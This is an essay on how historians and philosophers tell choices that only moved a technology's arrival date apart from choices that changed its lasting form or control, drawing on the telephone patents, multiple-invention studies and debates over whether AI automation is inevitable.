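# Whether historical choices changed when a technology arrived or what it became

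## Changing the date and changing the result

Historians of technology often ask what difference a particular choice made, such as an inventor's decision to file a patent or a government's decision to pay for a laboratory. Sometimes somebody else would have produced much the same technology a little later, so the choice only changed the date. Other choices have a lasting effect on how a technology works, what people use it for or who controls it. Philosophers, political scientists and historians have worked out ways of telling these cases apart, and the distinction now matters to arguments about nuclear weapons and about the companies developing artificial intelligence (AI). The distinction is not always clear, because a few years' difference in date can itself change the result if people settle something else in those years that is hard to undo.

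### The telephone in 1876

On 14 February 1876 the US Patent Office received two descriptions of a device for sending speech along a wire. Alexander Graham Bell, a 28-year-old speech teacher and amateur inventor, filed a patent application. Elisha Gray, a professional inventor of telegraph equipment, filed a caveat, which gave notice of an idea that the inventor still meant to develop and patent. By the usual account, Gray's caveat arrived a few hours after Bell's application. Their wording was nearly the same. Gray, in the caveat reproduced as *Exhibit 2*, described "a new art of transmitting vocal sounds telegraphically", and Bell claimed a method and apparatus for "transmitting vocal or other sounds telegraphically". Neither had yet sent an intelligible sentence through a wire. The office granted Bell's patent on 7 March.

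People often tell this as a race that Gray lost by an hour or two. But American law at the time gave patents to the first inventor, whereas most countries favoured the first person to file, as Beauchamp (2010), in *Who Invented the Telephone?*, points out. Where two papers overlapped, the office could open an interference, a proceeding to decide who had invented first. Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, quotes a letter in which Gray's attorney explained the position to Gray's financial backer, Samuel White. The commissioner of patents had held that the caveat, arriving later in the day than Bell's application, did not entitle Gray to an interference. Gray could still force one by filing a full application the next day. The attorney offered to have the papers ready but advised against it, and White wanted Gray to concentrate on the multiplex telegraph, a way of sending many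 messages at once over one wire. Gray dropped the matter. The few hours therefore cost Gray an automatic hearing, and Gray gave up the rest voluntarily. (Gray later came to think that the caveat had reached the office first, so even the order is open to some doubt.)

There is also a dispute about whether the two inventions were independent. Both papers described a transmitter in which the voice moves a wire in a liquid, varying the resistance of the circuit. Beauchamp notes that this feature was missing from a version Bell had notarised shortly before, and that the patent examiner owed money to one of Bell's lawyers. He calls the evidence of borrowing circumstantial but suggestive. The Supreme Court rejected the charge of fraud, and the physicist Benjamin Brown has since argued that Bell copied nothing. Marquette University's *Marquette professor settles 144-year controversy on invention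 of the telephone* (2020) summarises Brown's main evidence, a letter of 17 January 1876 from Bell's fiancée, which Brown takes to confirm that Bell added the liquid transmitter 30 days before Gray conceived of a similar one. That count appears to date Gray's idea to February, when he drew the device, but Hounshell has Gray working out the design the previous autumn, after watching two boys play with a tin-can telephone. The letter is therefore better evidence against copying than evidence of who had the idea first. The liquid transmitter matters little here in any case, since the first commercial telephones, of 1877, were improved versions of magnet-and-diaphragm instruments that Bell had tried in July 1875.

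Bell and Gray both designed a telephone, but it is less certain that anyone except Bell would have promoted one. In October 1875 Gray wrote that a talking telegraph had "no commercial value at present", and after watching Bell demonstrate one in June 1876 he still expected its commercial value to be limited. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, set up a telephone business in 1878, following the example Bell's company had set a year earlier. Without Bell, the idea might have remained undeveloped at the Patent Office for some time.

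The order of filing had some bearing on who controlled the telephone, but probably less than any of the business and legal decisions that followed. Bell's company sued over Western Union's telephones in 1878, and late in 1879 Western Union withdrew from the telephone to deal with rivals in its telegraph business. It handed over its exchanges in 55 cities in return for 20% of Bell's telephone rental revenue over 17 years, according to *Patent Scope, Not Invention, Decided the American Telephone Market*, published by the trade news outlet Broadband Breakfast. In 1881 a Boston judge ruled that Bell had "discovered a new art" and read the patent so broadly that it covered every kind of telephone, including better ones that other people had designed. Bell's lawyer, Chauncey Smith, had made the argument that won this ruling, and Bell had fought against it. British readers of the same patent thought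 the broad claim preposterous. The US Supreme Court upheld Bell's rights in 1888 by four votes to three, and the three dissenters favoured a Pennsylvania mechanic named Daniel Drawbaugh over both Bell and Gray. Beauchamp thinks the industry's history would have been quite different had one vote gone the other way.

### Replacement time and two kinds of contingency

Each of those judgements rests on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some past choice had been different. Some counterfactuals are much easier to assess than others. *The Value of Counterfactual Analysis* (Vinsel, 2014) takes up a distinction between open-ended "what if" speculation and constrained counterfactuals, which the historian Jack Brown drew while writing about a railway bridge that St. Louis never built. A constrained counterfactual concerns an alternative that decision-makers considered and turned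 down. Gray's unfiled application is constrained in this sense, because the attorney had put the option in writing and everyone involved knew the next legal step. It is far harder to work out what would have happened if Bell had never emigrated to America.

The replacement time is how long it would have taken someone else to produce the same development:

replacement time = counterfactual date − actual date

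Suppose that without Bell the first working telephone would have come in 1879. The replacement time would then be three years. Nobody can observe when an invention would have come without its inventor, so every replacement time is an estimate. One way to estimate it is from the record of how often inventors have duplicated each other's work.

Contingency of timing means that a choice changed when a development came, but the difference disappeared after the date when the development would have come anyway. Contingency of outcome means that a choice changed the development's lasting form, use or control, and the difference remained after that date. These definitions need to be narrow because writers use "contingency" loosely. In *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences*, Ballinger (2008) counted eight uses of the word, including chance, free will and unpredictability, and found authors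 who contradict one another about its meaning. Neither kind of contingency defined here requires anything to happen by chance.

The distinction is harder to draw when a choice directly changes only the date a technology arrives, but people settle some other matter between that date and the date it would otherwise have arrived. The telephone may be an example. Western Union gave up its telephone business in 1879 because its telegraph business was under pressure. If the same telephone had arrived five years later, with the same patent behind it, Western Union might have been free of that pressure and willing to fight on through the courts or insist on a larger share. Americans would have had telephones by 1884 either way, but perhaps from a different company. This example is speculative, but the same problem arises, with more at stake, when an atomic bomb is finished just before a war ends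 and might have been finished just after.

Windows and lock-in make such a case possible. A window is a period in which a choice can still settle something that becomes hard to change afterwards. Lock-in is the state that follows, in which an arrangement has become very difficult or impossible to change. If no window closes between the two dates, the choice's only lasting effects are the benefits and harms of having had the technology sooner.

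### Whether hastening is causing

Philosophers have approached the same problem through the theory of causation. Many start from what Collins, Hall and Paul present as the paradigm, in which events c and e both occur, and e would not have occurred without c. Bell's work fails that test as a cause of the telephone if Gray or someone else would have supplied one. Yet it would be odd to deny that Bell's work caused the telephone that people actually used. David Lewis, the philosopher most closely associated with the counterfactual approach, called such cases preemption. In the common kind described in *Causation As Influence*, the chain of events from one cause runs to completion before a backup cause can produce the effect. Problems like this are part of the reason for the forty years of doubt about any simple counterfactual analysis that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual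 Theories of Causation* (2001) reports.

Whether a choice changed a result depends largely on when two occurrences count as the same event. Jonathan Bennett, in *Event-causation*, imagines a bidder at an auction who waves his right hand but would otherwise have waved his left, so that the auctioneer would have taken a bid either way. If the left-handed wave would have been a different event, the bid did not depend on the wave that occurred. If it would have been the same event done slightly differently, the imagined alternative still includes that wave. Timing raises the same difficulty. Lawrence Lombard, in *Events* (1986), held that an event could not have occurred at any time other than its own. On that view, the invention of the telephone in 1879 would strictly have been a different event from the actual invention, and anything that shifts a date changes what happened. The view is consistent,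 but it makes nearly everything a cause of nearly everything after it.

Ordinary judgement is more selective. People usually count something that hastens an event as a cause of it, but not something that delays it. They readily say that a murderer caused a death, although the victim would have died eventually anyway, but they don't say this of a doctor who postponed a death, even if the patient would not have died on that later day without the treatment. In the standard example, from Bennett, heavy rain in April prevents a forest fire in May, and lightning sets the forest alight in June. Hardly anyone would call the rain a cause of the June fire. L. A. Paul, in *Keeping Track of the Time* (1998), built this asymmetry into the analysis by proposing that c causes e if, without c, e would have happened later or not at all.

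This partly explains why people credit the first inventor so readily. It also shows why asking whether Bell caused the telephone is a poor way to judge how much he mattered. Paul's test gives the same answer whether the replacement would have come a day or a century later, and it doesn't measure what, if anything, remained different afterwards. Hastening is still worth taking seriously, because an early arrival removes the interval in which something could have prevented the development altogether, and "it would have come anyway" is usually a claim about probabilities.

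### The description and the horizon

Whether a choice changed the result depends on how one describes the result. If the development is "a telephone", 1876 looks like contingency of timing with a fairly short replacement time, but if it is "Bell's monopoly of American telephones", it looks like contingency of outcome, and both descriptions can be right. Vinsel makes a similar point about the St. Louis bridge. A historian of the bridge wants to know why the engineer James Eads's design beat its rival, and finds that this depended a good deal on Eads's personality. A historian of railways sees the bridge as one more link in a network. But the choice of design affected the network too. By 1888 an average of 1,390 railway cars crossed the Eads bridge every day, and the rejected design, with its single track, could not have carried them.

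Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, represents possible histories as lines on a chart, starting from a diagram of branching histories much like one that the philosopher John Beatty published in 2006. Time runs from left to right, and the vertical distance between two lines shows how much the histories differ. Bouterse identifies contingency with lines that start close together and spread apart, and inevitability with lines that start apart and converge. Bouterse stresses that neither has much to do with whether the world is deterministic, since small differences can grow or shrink under strict causal laws too. On such a chart, contingency of timing appears as two lines that part and then rejoin at the counterfactual date, while contingency of outcome appears as two lines that stay apart. A change of date that crosses a closing window needs two charts, one for the technology's existence,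 on which the lines rejoin, and one for its control, on which they do not.

Most of the argument depends on the vertical axis, though, and the historical facts don't determine how to measure it. Bouterse accepts that such disputes are partly about what counts as "significantly different". Two people who agree on every fact about the telephone can still disagree about whether its history was contingent, because one is measuring how much the devices differ and the other how much the companies differ.

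Martin (2012), in *Is the Contingentist/Inevitabilist Debate a Matter of Degrees?*, offers a partial remedy, which is to specify each time what is contingent and upon what. Following Beatty, Martin calls an outcome contingent per se if the process leading to it is unpredictable even from a fully specified start, and contingent upon a starting condition if a different condition would have led to a different outcome, even if that outcome was predictable. Martin then sorts claims about contingency by the part of science they concern. Trivial contingency covers the everyday details of who did what and when, and it "alters the route science takes, but remains silent about its destination". Sociocultural contingency concerns institutions and communities. The remaining types concern methods, the interpretation of data, and theories. The five types do not form a scale from weak to strong, because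 someone can hold that methods were contingent and interpretations were not, or the reverse.

Martin wrote about scientific knowledge, and the scheme needs some adjusting for technology, where ownership can matter more than content. But specifying what was contingent, and on what, also works well for technology. Evidence can support or undermine the statement that control of American telephone service in the 1880s was contingent upon a broad reading of one claim in a patent, whereas "the telephone was contingent" is close to meaningless.

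Whether a choice appears to have changed the result depends as much on when the result is measured as on how it is described. Bell's two main patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the market. The Bell System operated 89% of American telephones on 1 January 1894 and 50% on 1 January 1908, according to the blog post *early U.S. telephone competition* by purple motes. Someone measuring in 1908 could reasonably say that the effect of the patents was wearing off. But by 1939, after two decades of buying up rivals, Bell's share was 83%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition*. Beauchamp regards the nineteenth-century monopoly as the foundation of that later dominance. That is plausible, since the patents gave the company its capital and its technical lead, but the purchases after 1913 were new choices that other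 managers or regulators could have made differently. Over a longer period, more such choices come between the original event and the result, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the event.

### Scoring a change that would have come anyway

In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (2022), William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder turned some of these considerations into a formula for comparing the long-run value of different actions. Suppose that an action brings the world into some state. Significance is the average value per year of being in that state, compared with not being in it. Persistence is how many years the state lasts. Contingency is the fraction of those years in which the world would not have been in that state without the action. The value of the action is the product of the three.

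If an inventor merely makes a technology arrive earlier, the inventor gets credit under the formula only for the value of those extra years, however long the technology lasts. Suppose telephones last 200 years, would have arrived two years later without a certain inventor, and fall out of use on the same date in both histories. Persistence is 200 years, contingency is 2/200, or 1%, and the product is the value of having telephones for two years. If telephones last 2,000 years, contingency falls to 0.1% and the product stays the same.

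That is the right answer for contingency of timing, but a careless user will go wrong when the shift in date has crossed a window, because they will score only the state "telephones exist". They also have to score a second state, such as "one company controls the telephones". If that state lasts 60 years and would never have come about on the later date, its contingency is 100%, and all 60 years count. The arithmetic is sound in both cases, but it doesn't show whether the second state has been left out.

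### Critical junctures and closing windows

Political scientists call a time when such second states are up for decision a critical juncture. Giovanni Capoccia and Daniel Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are substantially more likely to affect the outcome of interest than they are before or after it. The period must be short compared with the process it sets going, so it can last several years if its effects last for generations. It still counts as critical if people seriously considered a different arrangement and then kept the old one. Capoccia and Kelemen also insist on naming the institution, since a period can be critical for one and uneventful for another. The years from 1876 to 1888 fit the definition for the ownership of American telephones, but much less well for the existence of telephones.

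The idea belongs with path dependence, in which a later state depends on the order and timing of earlier events. Ballinger quotes the political scientist Paul Pierson, who holds that fairly small events can have large and lasting consequences if they come at the right moment. That condition matters for a choice that only changes a date. In most periods a shift of two years has no lasting effect, so the question is how likely the shift is to span the moment when an opportunity ends.

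Suppose that, as far as anyone knows, the window is equally likely to close at any point in a span of L years. If a choice brings a development forward by d years, and both the actual and the counterfactual date lie within the span, the chance that the window closes between them is d/L. A two-year shift therefore has a 10% chance of crossing the closing date if the span is 20 years, and a 50% chance if it is four years. The numbers are only illustrative, but the same shift matters five times as much with the shorter span, even though the technology and the choice are the same.

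The span in this calculation measures uncertainty about the closing date, not how long the window has been open. A question that has been open for a century can have a four-year span if it is sure to be settled within the next four years. Only the part of the shift that lies inside the span counts. If a development arrives one year before the end of a four-year span instead of one year after it, the shift has a 25% chance of crossing the closing date.

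An earlier arrival can change the result only if it crosses the closing date and also affects how people settle the matter. If the second step has a probability of 30%, a 50% chance of crossing becomes a 15% chance of changing the result, and a 10% chance becomes 3%. People disagree about how high that second probability is when one developer has a lead, meaning the time by which it is ahead of the next. Real closing dates are also seldom spread evenly, because they bunch around events such as a court's ruling, the end of a war or the signing of a contract. Western Union and Bell's company signed their contract on 10 November 1879, and a shift of a few months across that day could have mattered more than a shift of several years in the decade before it.

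## The view that choices only move the date

Some writers think that nearly all choices about important technologies affected only when the technology arrived, because other people would soon have produced the same thing. They think the change of date hardly ever affected the lasting result.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) state this view more boldly than most. In *The future of AI is already written*, they expect humanity to end up with "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever anyone now chooses. The three founded Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends with an advertisement for software engineers. They ask whether their own business should build AI agents that do entire jobs or tools that help people do them. They call this a false choice because somebody will build the agents anyway, and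 say the only real decision is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to begin it.

Proponents of this view argue that prerequisites limit the order in which inventions can appear. Nobody could build a telescope, for example, before someone had learned to grind lenses. They also argue that inventions follow soon after their prerequisites. Independent inventors often reach the same result at about the same time, as Bell and Gray did with the telephone, and they estimate that OpenAI trained its language model GPT-4 about two years after the necessary computing power became available. Isolated societies also arrive at the same basic technologies, which suggests to proponents that a problem often has only one efficient solution.

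Barnett and colleagues' next premise is that people can restrict a technology that has good substitutes but can't give up one that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. They argue that full automation offers such advantages because, unlike a tool, it doesn't need a person to use it. Somebody with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there, so any country that refused the robots would fall behind.

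The essay concludes that humanity will not permanently forgo a technology with large and immediate advantages. It also draws the much stronger conclusion that the order and manner of development are more or less fixed. Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which fits the first conclusion much better than the second.

### Inventions made more than once

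Aluminium smelting is the best case for this view. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently extracted aluminium by dissolving its oxide in molten cryolite and using electrolysis. Smelters all over the world still use the process. Without Hall, a replacement would have arrived less than a year later and worked in the same way, so the case supports a claim about the technology's form as well as its arrival. It doesn't support a claim about control, because two people inventing the same process doesn't determine which companies will hold the patents, in which countries, or for how long.

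The jet engine is weaker evidence for this view. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran an engine in Germany in March 1937, Frank Whittle ran one in Britain in April, and von Ohain's design was the first to fly, in 1939. The world would clearly have had jet engines without either man. But Germany and Britain were at war by the end of 1939, and each government cared much more about which side had jets than about whether jets existed.

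Sociologists were making the general argument a century ago. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009), quotes them on the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" With the word "given", Ogburn and Thomas take two earlier inventions for granted and ask only whether the next step was inevitable.

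The sociologist Robert K. Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern and that discoveries made only once need special explanation. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science* reproduces his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", even those that appear to have a single discoverer. His reasoning was that the first publication prevents the second discovery. Kelly quotes the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions when he saw that other authors had started along the same line. Merton also drew support from scientists' concern for priority, since people who hurry to publish presumably think that somebody is close behind them. An essay in the London Review of Books describes this as one of the more plausible arguments.

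This is a good reason to think that lists of multiples are too short. It also makes the thesis hard to refute, because any discovery with one discoverer can be counted as a forestalled multiple. The hurry is better evidence, though it comes mainly from crowded fields, where replacements are likely to be quick. Counting how often duplicates occur and measuring how far apart they are is a more promising test than asking what is true in principle.

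Merton's conditions are also stricter than those in later versions. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and when enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Kelly quotes the first condition but leaves out the second, which choices most obviously affect, since governments, companies and donors decide what many researchers work on. A defender can reply that attention follows needs and profits fairly reliably, and Merton did think that social needs and developments within science directed it. But that is a separate claim about incentives, and a list of duplicated inventions can't establish it, because the list includes only problems that several people had already chosen to work on.

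Merton still thought that individuals made a difference. He regarded a scientific genius as equivalent to many less talented scientists. Losing a genius would therefore delay a series of discoveries, even if other people eventually made them all.

Kelly's version of the thesis distinguishes more carefully between an invention and its particular form. Kelly thinks an electric incandescent bulb was inevitable, but a bulb with a carbonised bamboo filament was not. One history of Edison's light lists 23 earlier inventors of incandescent bulbs. According to a rule of thumb that Kelly reports from the inventor Danny Hillis, tens of thousands of people may think of the same invention at about the same time, but fewer than one in ten of them imagine how to do it. About one in ten of those work out the details, and one in ten of those get a design to work for long. Usually only one person gets the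 invention adopted.

Kelly takes this to mean that the bulb was inevitable but Edison had only one chance in 10,000 of being the person who succeeded. The same figures also suggest a weakness in arguments from multiple independent inventions. Many people could replace an inventor at the idea stage, but few could by the time someone has to make the invention work and sell it. If a technology arrives when people start using it, only those few count as replacements. This fits the telephone, since Gray had a design but saw no market for it.

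### What isolated societies had in common

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the societies of the Americas had been developing apart from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish still had in common, including irrigated and terraced farmland, street grids around public plazas, currency, the number zero and monumental stone buildings. Both also had monarchs, hereditary nobles, tax collectors and professional armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that certain technologies and social structures must emerge at given stages of development.

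The list is impressive evidence about types, but the essay also names the wheel among the inventions that separate civilisations developed independently, and that example is questionable. Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the essay, points out that people in Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts, even though the Maya built raised roads, one of which ran almost straight for more than sixty miles. They had no potter's wheels either. The usual explanation is that they lacked suitable draught animals. Drago doubts this, since people could have pushed carts or wheelbarrows, and the Incas loaded goods onto llamas instead of harnessing them.

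A defender might answer that wheels offered little advantage under those conditions. That may be right, but it weakens the claim that inventions follow quickly once their prerequisites exist. The Mesoamericans had roads and the idea of the wheel, but they had no carts until the Spanish brought them. Drago reasonably objects to counting the cart's arrival as convergence, because the spread of a technology from one society to another is no evidence that the second would have invented it.

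Kelly has more systematic evidence for a common order. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose separately in three regions of the Old World, 22 of which also arose in the Americas. When Kelly compared the sequences, their correlation with an identical order was 0.93 for the three regions and 0.85 for all four. Some of this order is unavoidable, since people need thread before they can make textiles. But metalworking also always comes after pottery, even though Kelly thinks it doesn't directly depend on it.

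These correlations are less decisive than they look. Troeng's catalogue contains only innovations that at least three regions made, so it leaves out those that a region missed. The order of neighbouring steps also has very little effect on correlations of this kind. Swapping every neighbouring pair in a list of 53 items would still leave a standard rank correlation of 0.998 with the original order. The broad sequence from stone blades to metal could therefore be almost fixed while the order of any two inventions a few years apart was entirely open.

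The conquest of Mexico counts against the view that dates don't matter. Spain and its allies took the Aztec capital in 1521, two years after Cortés landed. Smallpox and the local allies contributed much to the victory, but so did steel weapons and ocean-going ships. If the Aztecs would eventually have developed both, as the argument from convergence implies, then Spain only had them earlier, and that difference in dates helped decide who ruled Mexico for the next three centuries.

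### Technologies that people have held back

The most familiar objection to inevitability is that people have refused some technologies. Barnett and colleagues discuss nuclear power, which the United States nearly abandoned, but they think it proves little because coal, oil, gas and hydroelectric dams can do the same job at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons the better test because nothing else comes near them in destructive power. Many countries built or kept these weapons despite international efforts to limit them.

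The contrast supports the claim about permanent refusal, but it supports much less about form and control. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, the world total is far below its Cold War peak, and no state has used one in war since 1945. Physics did not require these numbers. Kelly notes that France invested heavily in nuclear power while the United States went on burning coal. Both countries had the technology, but they ended up with different energy systems.

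Barnett and colleagues add several attempts at control that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries and could not stop the growth of Protestantism. Early in the nineteenth century Britain banned the export of industrial machinery, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition, then gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. But these are failures to stop people copying something that already existed, which is a different matter from keeping anybody from inventing it. The list is also selective. China kept the secrets of silk production from spreading westward for centuries, despite the fortune that awaited anyone who obtained them. (That monopoly ended too, of course, and secrets travel faster now.)

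Drago objects that the position is unfalsifiable, because a defender can say that any technology people developed must have offered a decisive advantage and that any they held back can't have. A defender could answer this by stating in advance how large an advantage has to be for somebody to pursue it, and how soon they will. The essay does this only in part, by referring to quick and overwhelming advantages.

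Renewable energy is Drago's main counterexample. Governments subsidised solar and wind power while they still cost more than fossil fuels, and solar power in particular became cheaper as producers made more of it. Barnett and colleagues could accept all of this, because energy is the kind of field in which they think people have a choice. But the example somewhat weakens their rule that people can restrict a technology when good substitutes are available, because in this case people made the substitutes good by deciding to pay for them early.

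Other critics object that past failures happened among rival states with few ways to coordinate, and that coordination could improve. This is possible, but a defender can reply that the improvement might take a century, too late to affect a technology due within decades.

Human cloning is the hardest case for the essay, and Barnett and colleagues admit that it looks like a counterexample. They answer that cloning would take many decades, or even centuries, to give a country a meaningful advantage, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. The restraint so far is therefore weak evidence about technologies with immediate rewards. This is a fair point about whether people can refuse AI, but it also means that they count a restriction that holds for 25 years as mere delay, even though a window for action could easily close in that time.

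### Owner, rules and order

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has stated the idea of inevitability more precisely than anyone at Mechanize. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) calls it the technological completion conjecture. According to this conjecture, people will eventually obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology", provided that "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease".

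The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flying or smelting a metal cheaply, and more than one technology might provide the same capability. It gives no dates. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities sooner, and claims only that neglected ones will arrive eventually, once general progress has made them easy. He says the conjecture could be false if some possible capability remained too difficult however long people worked on it, or if people never developed it even though research in general continued.

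The condition in Bostrom's conjecture also matters, because a large enough catastrophe would end the research. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm and did not report an attack. Nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had. But if there was a real chance of a nuclear exchange, whether the condition held briefly depended on one man's judgement.

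Even if the condition is met, Bostrom says that the results may depend on the order in which technologies arrive, the laws and culture around them, the choices of individuals and institutions, and chance. People may also obtain a capability and never use it. So somebody can accept the whole conjecture and still think that choices determine nearly everything people care about. Moving from "this type of technology will exist" to "this company will own it" or "these rules will govern it" requires a further premise that the same incentives also determine the owner and the rules. The closest the Mechanize essay comes to evidence for this premise is its comparison of Aztec and Spanish institutions, which works only at a very coarse level, where two societies with kings and tax collectors count as the same.

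Kelly, who believes in inevitability, provides some of the best evidence against the further premise. During the Second World War, six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States independently worked out the four-factor formula, which is used to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. According to the historian Spencer Weart, four of the teams treated it mainly as theory. The other two built it into their experiments, and one of those two produced the bomb. The formula would have existed without any one of the teams, but what each did with it mattered a great deal. Kelly tells a similar story about the transistor. Two physicists at a Westinghouse laboratory in Paris invented one within months of Bell Labs, but Westinghouse saw no market for it in France and closed the laboratory.

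Prerequisites fix only part of the order in which inventions arrive. If invention B needs invention A, A has to come first. But if a third invention, C, needs neither, it can come before, between or after them. Drago makes this point about computer security, where he sees no reason why new means of attack must come before new means of defence. Deliberately speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones is called differential technological development.

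Drago applies the idea to Mechanize's choice between agents and tools. Companies have good reason to build AI that assists people while ordinary workers have money to spend on it. If automation took away enough of those workers' incomes first, the market for assistance might never grow large enough to make it cheap, and the order of events would then determine which form AI took. Barnett and colleagues would answer that full substitutes win in the long run because human effort limits what any tool can do. If they are right about the costs, assistance could only delay that outcome. Neither side has much evidence yet, and both have a commercial interest, Barnett and colleagues through Mechanize and Drago through Workshop Labs, a company he co-founded that is working on AI models that act for individual users.

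### What a delay can change

*Water Above the Ocean*, a blog post written as a reply by someone who professes to be more of a technological determinist than most people, accepts that some end points are close to inevitable but argues that this settles little. It compares former British possessions. Britain was too small to govern a distant empire for ever, so America, India, Canada and Australia would all have become independent eventually. America left quickly, and still protects free speech unusually strongly because that was a priority in the 1780s. Canada and Australia left slowly and peacefully. Independence in India came with a partition that displaced millions, and India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours. The comparison is loose, because these countries already differed in many ways, and how and when they left can't explain all of their later histories. Still,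 it shows that "they would all have become independent anyway" leaves out much of what was at stake.

Barnett and colleagues themselves think that dates matter. They want to accelerate automation because they expect it to bring medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives, and a cure that comes fifty years later would be too late for most people now living. Someone can be sure that a thing will happen and still want it sooner, so Drago is wrong to call them inconsistent for recruiting people to a cause they consider inevitable. But because they care so much about the date, they can't dismiss the harms of an early one by saying that the technology was coming anyway. *Water Above the Ocean* identifies the main harm, which is that society has less time to adapt and prepare. It also acknowledges that slowing down does harm, including the deaths of children whom better technology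 would have saved.

The choice between hastening and waiting also looks different for a group than for one of its members. Suppose five companies are developing the same system and would all finish within a few months of each other. Each can truthfully say that its withdrawal would change the date by only months. If all five stopped, the delay could be longer, and a law or an agreement might cover all five. Mechanize's argument for its own conduct relies on what would happen if one company withdrew, while the claim that humanity has no say relies on something closer to what would happen if they all did.

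Belief in inevitability may also shorten the replacement time. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes people who think AI will inevitably transform society from those, such as Bostrom, who think it only likely. The paper argues that belief in inevitability creates competitive pressure to be first. A company that expects its rivals to build a system regardless has a reason to start at once, and rivals who reason the same way will be close behind. The companies' expectations about each other will then prove correct, partly because they all acted on them.

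## The view that moving all progress earlier matters little

Someone can accept that choices change when technologies arrive, and that the timing matters to people alive then, and still think that bringing progress forward does little for the world in the long run. Paul Christiano (2013) argued in *How useful is “Progress”?* that faster progress changes how soon humanity gets somewhere but not where it is going. He concluded that speed has little value unless one is in a hurry.

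The claim concerns progress in general, not any single invention. If science, wealth, laws and moral attitudes all moved ten years ahead, people in 2040 would live as they would otherwise have lived in 2050. They would be better off, but the gain would last only until progress levelled off, after which people would live no better than they would have anyway. Progress of the familiar kind can't continue for ever. An economy that grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years would end up about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A richer society may cope better with danger, but many of the worst dangers now come from people's own inventions, and faster progress brings those forward too.

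### Speed and direction

In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, Beckstead (2013) separates three kinds of benefit an action can have. Curing a child's blindness has proximate benefits, which are short-run and fairly predictable. It may also speed up development, because the child might grow up to make the country's economy grow slightly faster. Occasionally an action causes a trajectory change, which alters the course of development itself.

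Beckstead uses Edison's light bulb as an example of speeding up development, since somebody else would have invented one later. He says the same is probably true of computers, the printing press and the wheelbarrow, though the wheelbarrow is an awkward example given the Mesoamerican evidence. His possible trajectory changes include the rise of Christianity and the writing of the US Constitution. The particular men who wrote the Constitution could easily have written something different, and it has been hard to amend ever since. Preventing human extinction would be the extreme case of a trajectory change. *Past and future trajectory changes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explicitly excludes anything that would have happened a little later anyway. Speeding up development is therefore contingency of timing applied to everything at once, while a trajectory change is a contingency of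 outcome that lasts for a very long time.

Beckstead thinks trajectory changes matter far more than speeding up progress. He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. The expected length of the future is then at least 10 billion years, so lowering the risk of extinction by one in a million adds 10,000 expected years, while people could realistically bring progress forward by a few decades at best. This comparison depends heavily on the chance of surviving for 100 trillion years. With only the 1% chance of a billion years, the same reduction in risk would add 10 expected years, and speeding up progress would look much more competitive.

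*Astronomical Waste* had ranked the two in the same order a decade earlier. In it, Bostrom argued that each year of delay in settling the universe means an extremely large number of happy lives are never lived, but that utilitarians should still try to maximise the chance that settlement happens at all rather than its pace. So these writers treat speed as unimportant only by comparison.

### The area under the curve

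The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, made the comparison more exact by drawing it as a graph. Time runs along the bottom, and the height of the curve is the value humanity achieves per year. For a classical utilitarian, the height is all the happiness in that year minus all the suffering. Other accounts of value also work if they allow value to be added up and assigned to dates. The value of the whole future is the area under the curve, and the value of an action is the area it adds or removes. Ord gives a future year the same weight as a present one. The method does not account for rights, or for rules that people should keep whatever the consequences.

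Ord describes four simple ways to alter the curve. An advancement slides it left, so humanity reaches every later level a fixed time sooner. A speed-up squeezes it sideways, so people achieve in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010. A gain lifts the whole curve by a fixed amount, and an enhancement lifts it by a fixed proportion, such as 1%.

Many apparently permanent improvements are actually temporary ones or advancements. For example, a scientific discovery that somebody else would have made ten years later improves only those ten years. Ord thinks even the agricultural revolution was probably just an advancement, because farming began independently in at least five parts of the world. He is less sure about the industrial revolution, and suggests the phonetic alphabet, which people invented only once, may have been a true speed-up. Saving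 a species or a work of art from destruction is more likely to be a gain, because nobody could replace either one later. Improving humanity's guiding values could be an enhancement if those values were about to become locked in.

### A year earlier, with a fixed end or a moving one

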